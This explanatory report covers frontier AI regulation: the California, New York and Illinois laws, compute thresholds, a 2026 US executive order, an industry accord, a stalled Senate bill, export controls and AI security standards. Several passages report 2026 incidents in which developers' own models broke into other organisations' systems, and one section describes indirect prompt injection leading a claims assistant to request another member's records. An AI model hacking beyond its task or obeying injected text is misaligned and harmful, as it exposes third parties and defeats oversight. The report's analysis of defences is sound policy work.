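| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for the framework |
| What to publish about securing unreleased weights | The developer's cybersecurity practices | The developer's cybersecurity practices | How the developer maintains cybersecurity |
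| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, mainly a basic report on each new model. Only Illinois requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A public lawsuit by a state attorney general might hurt such a company's reputation more than the penalty would hurt its finances.

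### Describing security and keeping to the description

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) quotes one of them as "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights".

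The words "comply with" make a company's published promises legally binding, but the word "approaches" lets the company decide what to promise. The law does not specify how many employees may have access to the weights or what kind of attacker the defences must withstand. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill confirms that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The New York and Illinois laws follow the same model.

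"Unreleased" weights could mean the weights of models that are not yet on sale, or any weights that the developer has not published. The second reading makes more sense, because the weights of a hosted model are as worth stealing after launch as before it. A careful developer would protect them in both periods.

This approach can penalise a company for being specific. Suppose one developer promises that two senior engineers will approve every copy of its weights, and an engineer then makes a copy with only one approval. The developer has broken its framework and could face a penalty. A rival promises only "strong security measures appropriate to the risk" and lets 200 people copy its weights freely. The rival's security is much worse, but a prosecutor would have more trouble proving a violation.

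SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, but exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer may also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and may redact details to protect its cybersecurity. Some redaction is necessary because a full account of the defences would help a thief, but it leaves outsiders with little to judge. The state receives some further information in private, including developers' assessments of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. *Artificial intelligence models*, the California Legislature's text of SB 53, exempts these assessments from public-records requests.

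Lawmakers chose this light approach deliberately. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request after the veto, proposed "trust but verify" instead.

The best argument for this approach is that nobody knows much about what the right rules are. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because fixed rules go out of date. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective rules, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own practices but makes them disclose the evidence. Officials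 then check the companies' claims and learn what a stricter law should contain. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also praises the approach for leaving room to experiment.

Critics accept much of this but say the "verify" half is missing. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check whether a company keeps its promises, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers or suspicion. It also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Ziosi and colleagues, who support the law, also want California to build up independent evaluation and ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

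Events in 2026 strengthened the critics' case. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked for a tougher version after its models broke into Hugging Face. The state government went further in November, when the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI companies. It also recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment, and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not yet binding, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation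 in January.

Uncertainty is a convincing reason to delay specific requirements for only some parts of a framework. Nobody can yet specify in a statute which test results should stop the release of a model, so it is reasonable to collect different companies' answers first. Basic security is more settled, as it is under the GDPR, so a state could already require developers to limit and log access to unreleased weights. Adding a short list of such minimum requirements to the existing duty to disclose would remove the advantage developers now gain from making vague promises.

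### Working out which side of the line a model falls on

Engineers estimate the computation for a model's main training run with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to improve the model. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these "active" parameters count.

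A model with 200 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

This is nearly five times the EU threshold but less than half the states' threshold. The model would have crossed the EU threshold after training on about 8 trillion tokens and would need about 83 trillion to cross the states'. If this were a developer's largest model, the developer would have to follow Article 55 but would have no duties under the three state laws, even if it earned billions of dollars a year.

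The formula leaves out later training, which the laws include. The states count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. In this example, later training would have to use another 5.2 × 10^25 operations, more than the main run, to reach the states' threshold.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covers too many models. The Code's lead drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise it, look at measures other than computation, or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. The states' threshold now appears to exclude some of the models it was meant to cover. It was always more selective than the EU's, and Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) noted in *California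 Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that few models exceeded it when SB 53 passed.

### Capable models below 10^26 operations

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took considerably fewer. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points to a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so later training does not push these models above 10^26 operations.

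Anthropic may still be subject to the state laws. The National Law Review explains that a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and the word "most" suggests that at least one Claude model exceeded 10^26 operations. But the framework that SB 53 requires, and the report a developer must publish before each launch, have to cover only the developer's frontier models. If a Claude model falls below the threshold, California does not require Anthropic to describe how it protects that model's weights, however capable the model is. Anthropic may choose to cover the model anyway, but it is less clear that the state could then penalise the company for not doing what it said it would.

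A rival that kept every model below the threshold of 10^26 operations would have no duties under these laws, and better training methods make that easier. In the replies to backslashN's post, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer using those methods could now train an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations. These numbers are one outsider's guesses, but any similar gain in efficiency would let developers train more capable models without crossing the threshold.

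Kaplan's disclosure also weakens the claim that computation is easy to verify. A developer can count its own operations, but Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Nesov had guessed that each model in an earlier Claude family took about 3 × 10^26 operations and has now revised the estimate down. Regulators would face the same difficulty unless they could inspect the company's records.

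The EU's rules are better able to cover capable models below 10^26. The example model above is still well over the EU's threshold, and many of the Claude models Kaplan describes may be too. If one were not, the Commission could still designate it, whereas the state laws include no equivalent power.

Computation has the hard-to-replace advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when the developer can't yet know exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a large training run remains a reasonable sign that a developer needs watching, although the lack of one doesn't reliably show that a developer can be left alone.

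OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set themselves limits based partly on another measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss reflects better training methods as well as more computation. But Kaplan points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A law based on loss alone could therefore miss some of the abilities that worry legislators most.

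It would be more practical to keep the 10^26 threshold as an automatic trigger and let the state add models that perform as well as those above it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. The first two criteria favour a test based on computation, while the third now counts against it. The department can only recommend a new definition, which the Legislature would have to adopt.

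## United States federal policy and the dispute over binding rules

Congress has not passed a law equivalent to the European and state rules for the most capable models. Federal policy consists mainly of an executive order that invites developers to let the government test their models, an accord that the leaders of six companies signed in September 2026, and older powers such as export controls. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It cannot on its own impose duties on a private company, and a later president can revoke it.

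### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The official text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with one kind of dangerous capability, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, which the EU Code of Practice also covers. Section 3 sets up the process:

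1. Testing. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks.
2. Designation. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. Government access. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
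4. Trusted partners. The developer and the government together choose which organisations get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. No licence. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The 30 days are counted back from the date trusted partners receive a model, not its public release. If a developer plans to give partners a model on 1 October, the government could have it from about 1 September. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's, so the developer could launch on 2 October or wait until spring. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days of review before public release, but industry representatives argued that this would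 slow their launches.

Designating models by capability avoids one weakness of the state laws, which can miss a very capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will be covered, because the tests are classified. Some secrecy is justified because published test questions could end up in training data, which would make a model's score meaningless, and they might show attackers which techniques worry the government most.

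The order requires appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections when the government gets access to a covered model, but it sets no such requirements for the developer's own copy of the weights. A company could cooperate fully with the NSA's testing and still let hundreds of employees download the model.

Other parts of the order are about defence. Agencies had 30 days to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, and to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get security tools more easily. The health insurer with the claims assistant has no new duties under the order, but it may benefit from the patches.

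### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to turn section 3 into a working framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that they met the deadline, but the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A day later, officials went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Three people familiar with the discussions said that the White House did not plan to publish it, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported.

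CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October that this had not changed, leaving it unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It appears to have stayed unpublished since.

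The best evidence of the framework's contents is a report in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that people expected it to mirror evaluations of advanced models that were already under way. If they were right, the large developers probably had to change little. But a company that officials had not briefed would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports critics' fear that the government is quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

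The secrecy has critics on both the right and the left. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders will not learn the evaluation criteria, which companies are involved or who the trusted partners are. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The law firm Ropes & Gray made a milder version of this argument in June in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to the substantial machinery it creates, including the NSA's tests and a government-managed review window.

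The order contains no penalty for declining to join the voluntary scheme, though a developer that hopes to sell to federal agencies, or fears that officials will use some other power against it, may not feel free to decline. The claim that the scheme is a hidden licensing system needs evidence of what happens to a developer that declines. The strongest evidence would be a covered model whose developer released it without taking part. Outsiders can't look for such a case because the government has published neither the list of covered models nor the names of participants.

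### Export controls

The order's refusal to grant a licensing power applies only to section 3 and does not limit powers that other laws give the government. Export control is the most important of these powers for AI models. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

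The Biden administration applied these controls to models in January 2025, with a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The department can also act without a general rule, by notifying a single company in writing that a particular product needs a licence. It did this in 2022 with the chipmaker Nvidia, for exports of advanced chips to China.

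In June 2026 the department sent Anthropic a letter about export licences. *The Captured Exception*, a personal commentary by Harmonious Discourse, dates the letter to about ten days after the executive order. According to the commentary, Anthropic could not realistically check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide. One commentator's account is not enough to establish what the letter legally required, which models it covered or how the matter ended.

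If the account is broadly right, it supports the critics who see licensing in practice, although the licensing comes from export law rather than the framework. Such licensing would also extend export control considerably. The Commerce Department has generally treated remote use of software on a company's servers as a service, not an export of the software, and someone who types questions into a hosted model never receives the weights.

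Whatever the letter's exact terms, a government order to the insurer's supplier could make the model behind the claims assistant unavailable at short notice, even if neither company had suffered a breach. The exit plan that the EU's DORA law requires for critical services should therefore cover this case, with either a second model that the insurer has already tested or enough staff to process claims by hand.

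### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and xAI's founder Elon Musk. Duball gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems. They also promised to have independent external auditors check whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports.

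The accord has no announced enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, he promised to name an overseer within days and suggested a committee of about ten people. As of early December, it was not clear whether he had appointed either. Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had previously promised to.

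Existing law might still make the promises partly enforceable. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive. Investors in a listed company might also sue. Neither route helps much if the company hires an undemanding auditor, because the accord sets only broad requirements for the audits. A useful audit would need a defined scope, access to the relevant systems and some way for outsiders to learn if the company ignored the findings.

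### The stalled Senate bill

Senators were negotiating something stronger that same month. Reuters first reported the talks on 11 September, in a story by Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. A second Reuters story, reposted as Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), describes the main proposals, based on a Senate aide and lobbyists:

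- Developers would have a "duty of care", and the commerce secretary could ask them to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.
- The secretary could send government auditors to test the companies' products.
- The government could seek to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge this in federal court.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

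Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". The same difficulty arises with "appropriate" in data protection law. Government auditors could clarify the duty over time by telling companies what they consider inadequate.

The effect of the blocking power depends heavily on whether officials must persuade a judge before they can stop a release, which the senators had not settled. If they must, the developer can launch while the case is being prepared. If the government's order takes effect at once, the developer has to wait while it appeals, and even a mistaken order could cost it months of sales. A short automatic pause followed by a quick hearing would limit both problems, though judges would need access to technical and perhaps classified evidence.

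The talks then stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that the two lead negotiators, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, expected no committee action before the November election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress in January. Any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Even a bill that passed would face a president who has said that existing powers are adequate.

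Democrats have also made proposals. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, and a framework from the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee for addressing catastrophic risks.

### What each side would have to show

The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The vice president praised this approach at the event covered in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump argues that outsiders struggle to examine such complex models and that the United States is in a race with China that has no second place. The approach can work only if companies are willing to accept costly delays when tests go badly and every developer whose models matter takes part.

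OpenAI's record is mixed. Rugaber and colleagues report that it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. But Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had earlier pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The halt also came under intense public pressure, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do under little public scrutiny.

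Supporters of binding standards, including the coalition behind a public letter in September 2026, doubt that companies have enough incentive to prevent harm. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told reporters that the companies are racing each other while the American public bears the costs. In a hypothetical case, a month's delay costs a developer $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $50 billion disaster by four percentage points. The delay is worth $2 billion to society (4% of $50 billion). But if the developer expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage, the delay is worth just $400 million to it, less than the $1 billion it would lose by waiting, so it launches.

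A legal duty to wait, or full liability for the damage, would change that decision. But this argument holds only if someone can estimate the risk reasonably well. Supporters of binding rules therefore need to show that officials can tell dangerous models from safe ones and would keep the rules up to date. They also have to answer the argument about China. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, thinks Congress can set guardrails against the most serious threats without giving up the American lead.

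A third position, put forward in the law and policy journal Just Security, is that securing AI labs is a national-security task. The government has intelligence on foreign spies that no company can get, and long experience of protecting secrets. Proponents need to show that hostile states are a leading threat to the labs and that government help would stop attacks that a well-funded company could not. The position is more persuasive for the theft of model weights than for this summer's testing incidents, in which the developers' own models broke into other organisations' systems. It also offers little to the insurer's members, whose records criminals may steal for money.

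The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, favours established security practice without new AI-specific powers, so that officials don't gain a say over which software people may publish. Supporters of this position can point out that a misconfigured network connection, which contributed to the incidents at Anthropic, is an ordinary mistake that ordinary measures can fix. They would have to show that most serious failures are similar and that existing law can deal with the rest.

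Existing law may be hard to apply when no person intended the break-in. The executive order asks prosecutors to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to hack, but the main federal hacking statute generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. Civil courts may provide an answer sooner. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, in which the plaintiffs argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. If they win, the case that new powers are unnecessary would be stronger. Ordinary security practice would still not settle whether a developer should sell a model that works as designed and is very good at hacking.

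The case for a binding rule is strongest for independent audits. The accord's signatories have already promised them and acknowledged in its text that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". A law would add little burden for a company that keeps its promise, and it would stop a less careful rival from gaining an advantage by skipping the audit. A power to block models needs more justification, because outsiders cannot yet judge whether the government's tests predict real harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should have verifiable evidence for AI's high-stakes outputs, rather than having to accept them on faith in institutions. The same reasoning applies to the government's tests. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the criteria, the number of models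 tested and how often a result changed a release.

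## Turning legal duties into a list of controls

Technical standards supply some of the detail that a legal duty of "appropriate" security leaves out. They break the duty into narrower requirements, which a company can turn into controls (specific measures such as encryption or staff vetting). A company that followed a recognised standard can also explain its choices more easily to a regulator, although most AI security standards have no legal force of their own.

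### How a standard gains legal effect

According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, a harmonised standard begins when the European Commission asks one or more of the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write it. The Commission then reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, which triggers the presumption of compliance.

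EN 18286, the quality management standard for developers of high-risk AI, is the only one that appears to have completed this process for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October as the date of its legal effect. Following the standard does not create a presumption of conformity with the security duties in Article 15.

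### ETSI's 13 principles

ETSI EN 304 223 is a finished standard specifically for AI security. It is based on guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in 2023 and the voluntary code that followed in January 2025. In the consultation on that code, the UK government found that support for each principle ranged from 83% to 90%. ETSI adopted the European version on 8 December 2025.

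ETSI (2025) divides the 13 principles into 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain "shall", which marks a requirement a company must meet to claim it follows the standard. The other 23 contain only "should", which marks a recommendation. The table uses "deployers" for what ETSI calls System Operators.

| Phase | Principle | Who is mainly responsible | "Shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
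| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI threats | Developers, deployers, data custodians | 4 | 1 |
| | 2. Design for security as well as function | Developers, deployers | 8 | 1 |
| | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, deployers | 5 | 2 |
| | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, deployers | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, deployers, data custodians | 6 | 1 |
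| | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, deployers | 5 | 1 |
| | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, deployers, data custodians | 6 | 0 |
| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 3 | 3 |
| | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, deployers | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Nobody named for the principle; mostly deployers in its provisions | 4 | 1 |
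| Maintenance | 11. Supply updates and patches | Developers, deployers | 2 | 2 |
| | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, deployers | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, deployers | 2 | 0 |

Some provisions are concrete. A developer that supplies model components must publish cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the files that let a customer check that nobody has altered them. A deployer must tell users before it updates a model and rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use. The insurer would probably have to run new tests whenever the AI company replaces the model behind the claims assistant.

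Some controls are nearly as open to interpretation as the laws they are meant to clarify. For confidential model weights, ETSI requires only "proportionate protections", whereas the research organisation RAND defines security levels by how capable an attacker each level should stop.

The UK government commissioned Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* to fill in some of the detail. It gives examples for four kinds of project, including a chatbot that an organisation builds on another company's hosted model, which closely matches the insurer's assistant. According to the guide, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously, for high-risk systems, to once a year for low-risk ones. Sotiropoulos also expects organisations to follow the code's recommendations unless their type of model makes them inapplicable, which is stricter than "should" sounds.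 The guide doesn't cover how to check that a company has met each provision, but a separate ETSI specification, TS 104 216, does.

ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says the standard is positioned to support the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, particularly for high-risk systems, but this does not make it a harmonised standard.

### The draft standard for high-risk systems

The standard intended to support Article 15's security duties, prEN 18282, is still a draft. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it covers only weaknesses specific to AI, so a developer needs other standards for its servers and networks. The draft is written for high-risk systems, but developers of other systems can use it too.

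For each of the five problems Article 15 lists, such as data poisoning, the draft contains measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks, and to limit the damage. It also includes a clause on generative models and defines direct prompt injection, where the attacker types the instructions, and indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides them in a document the system later reads. Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, so these definitions should make it harder for a developer to argue that it had no duty to consider the attack. A chapter on testing covers attempts to extract confidential data, exercises in which testers play the attacker, and criteria for accepting the results.

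If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft allows a developer to use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

National standards bodies collected comments on the CEN-CENELEC draft between May and July 2026. The Lithuanian entry gives the dates as 15 May to 14 July, while DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's listing, gives 15 July as the last day. By early December there appeared to be no public result. A catalogue entry from the summer gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, but this could easily slip because the draft reached the enquiry stage more than eight months after the due date in that entry.

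CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the enquiry is positive. The drafting committee then deals with the comments in the next version. It is unclear whether prEN 18282 will skip the vote. If it does, developers will get a usable text sooner, but it may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

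EN 18286 took about eleven weeks to go from announcement to legal effect. If prEN 18282 comes out on 12 January and moves at the same pace, developers could rely on it from about the end of March 2027, eight months before the first high-risk duties apply. A one-year delay would leave them without it when those duties start.

Until the standard takes effect, a developer can sensibly use the draft's attacks and tests as a working list and follow ETSI's requirements where they fit. It can also record which version it used and the reasons for any departures. It should distrust any supplier that claims to be certified to "EN 18282", because no such European standard exists yet. ETSI's standard is free to download, but DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft.

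The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has also criticised the process, asking the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026, published on 27 November). Transparency matters more for a harmonised standard than for ordinary guidance, because the people who write it in effect decide what will usually count as compliance with the law.

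### NIST's drafts and ISO's certificates

The US government's standards agency, NIST, is working on two documents that would help companies choose controls for AI, and neither is final. The first, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists the results that a security programme should achieve. The profile divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

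That text was a preliminary draft, open for comments until 30 January 2026. At a workshop that month, participants asked for consistent terminology and worked examples, and discussed how to keep the profile stable over time. In August, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) said the feedback would inform the "next draft". No final version appears to have followed.

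The second is a set of control overlays. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls, counting variations, and an overlay selects and adapts the relevant ones for a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, covering generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. So far NIST lists only a concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models. The outline could help the insurer with a pricing system, but nothing comparable exists yet for its claims assistant.

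NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026 because an executive order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays still cover the same ordinary AI systems. NIST left its older documents unchanged, so finding them may require searching under both names.

The international standard ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, which is how a company identifies risks, assigns responsibility for them and reviews the results. ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for AI, and covers matters such as fairness as well as security. Independent auditors can certify a company to either standard, but a certificate does not show that a claims assistant will refuse to show one member another member's file.

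| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 (quality management) | Final | Presumption of compliance with the AI Act's quality management duty |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Final | None under the AI Act |
| UK Code of Practice | Final | None; voluntary |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | None unless the Commission cites the final version |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | None; guidance |
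| NIST control overlays | Concept paper and one outline | None; guidance |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Final | None under the AI Act; a contract can require them |

### Keeping one member's records from another

One of the insurer's clearest duties is to stop its assistant from showing a member someone else's medical records. The GDPR and HIPAA both require this in general terms. Article 15 probably does not apply to claims handling. To turn the duty into something an engineer can build, the insurer finds the matching provisions in ETSI's standard, chooses a control for each, and decides in advance what would prove that it works.

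| Legal duty | ETSI provision | Control | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: security appropriate to the risk. HIPAA: limit access to electronic medical records | 5.1.2-6: give the system only the permissions its function requires | The insurer's software checks who has logged in and refuses to fetch any file that person may not see | Logged in as member A, a tester requests B's file through the chat and directly from the file tool. Every attempt fails |
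| Same | 5.2.1-4: protect sensitive data against unauthorised access | The software stores each member's chats and search results separately | A tester puts a made-up phrase in A's file, then tries and fails to retrieve it from B's account |
| GDPR: test security measures regularly | 5.2.5-2: test before deployment | Staff run both tests before launch and after every change to the model or software | Dated results, including failures and how staff fixed them |
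| HIPAA: record activity in systems that hold medical records | 5.4.2-1: log system and user actions | The log shows who was logged in and whose file the software opened | A weekly search for mismatches finds a fake one that a tester planted |

The first control works because the check happens outside the model. A fraudster's hidden text might cause the model to request B's file, but the software would still block the request. The rule needs exceptions for parents who manage a child's claims and for claims staff, who should be able to open only the cases assigned to them. Most official guidance on agents recommends such limits.

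The insurer could instead tell the model never to reveal another member's records. This would be cheaper, but it would be much harder to prove that it works. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get those records and the model refuses every time. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would still pass this test about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The insurer could therefore be fairly confident only that fewer than about 1 in 100 similar attempts would succeed. At 10,000 attempts a year, that would still allow up to about 100 leaks, and a determined attacker would try methods the testers had not thought of.

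### Do checklists reward paperwork?

Critics often say that security standards teach companies to produce documents instead of preventing breaches. ETSI's standard could have the same result. Its principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring contain 15 provisions, of which 11 are only recommendations. A deployer must log what its system and users do and test the system before launch, but it doesn't have to analyse the logs or use independent testers. The insurer could meet both requirements with logs that nobody reads and tests written by the team that built the assistant.

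Supporters of a common baseline reply that many breaches come from basic mistakes, which a list is good for catching. For example, a company that had seriously applied ETSI's provisions on protecting data and testing would probably have noticed the exposed records at Chat & Ask AI. There is also evidence from Britain, where officials report that organisations with the five basic controls covered by the Cyber Essentials certificate make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Some of that difference probably arises because careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate, and the figure doesn't measure protection against AI-specific attacks.

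The misconfigured tests at Anthropic give some support to both sides. ETSI requires developers to use technical controls to keep their development environments separate. A similar rule for test environments would have required the right control, but it would have prevented the break-ins only if someone had checked that the models had no internet access.

The baseline is therefore worth having if companies treat its recommendations on log analysis and independent testing as requirements. The insurer can do this in its own policies and ask the same of the AI company by contract. Anyone assessing the insurer's work should also look beyond the completed table. For example, an auditor could log in as a test member, request another member's file and see whether the system releases it.

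## Protecting the data a model is trained on and the data its developer keeps

The insurer's permission check works because its software can block access to the files that hold members' records. If a company trains a model on those records, parts of them may end up in the model's weights, where no such check applies. Anyone who can use the model may then be able to extract those parts without access to the original files. Developers create a separate risk when they keep customers' conversations, because staff can read the conversations or train models on them, and thieves can steal them.

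### How a model memorises text

A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the correct tokens more likely. Grammar and common facts help predict most text, but no general rule predicts a particular person's phone number. The model can only get better at predicting the number by retaining information about the number itself, and each repetition in the training data strengthens this memorization.

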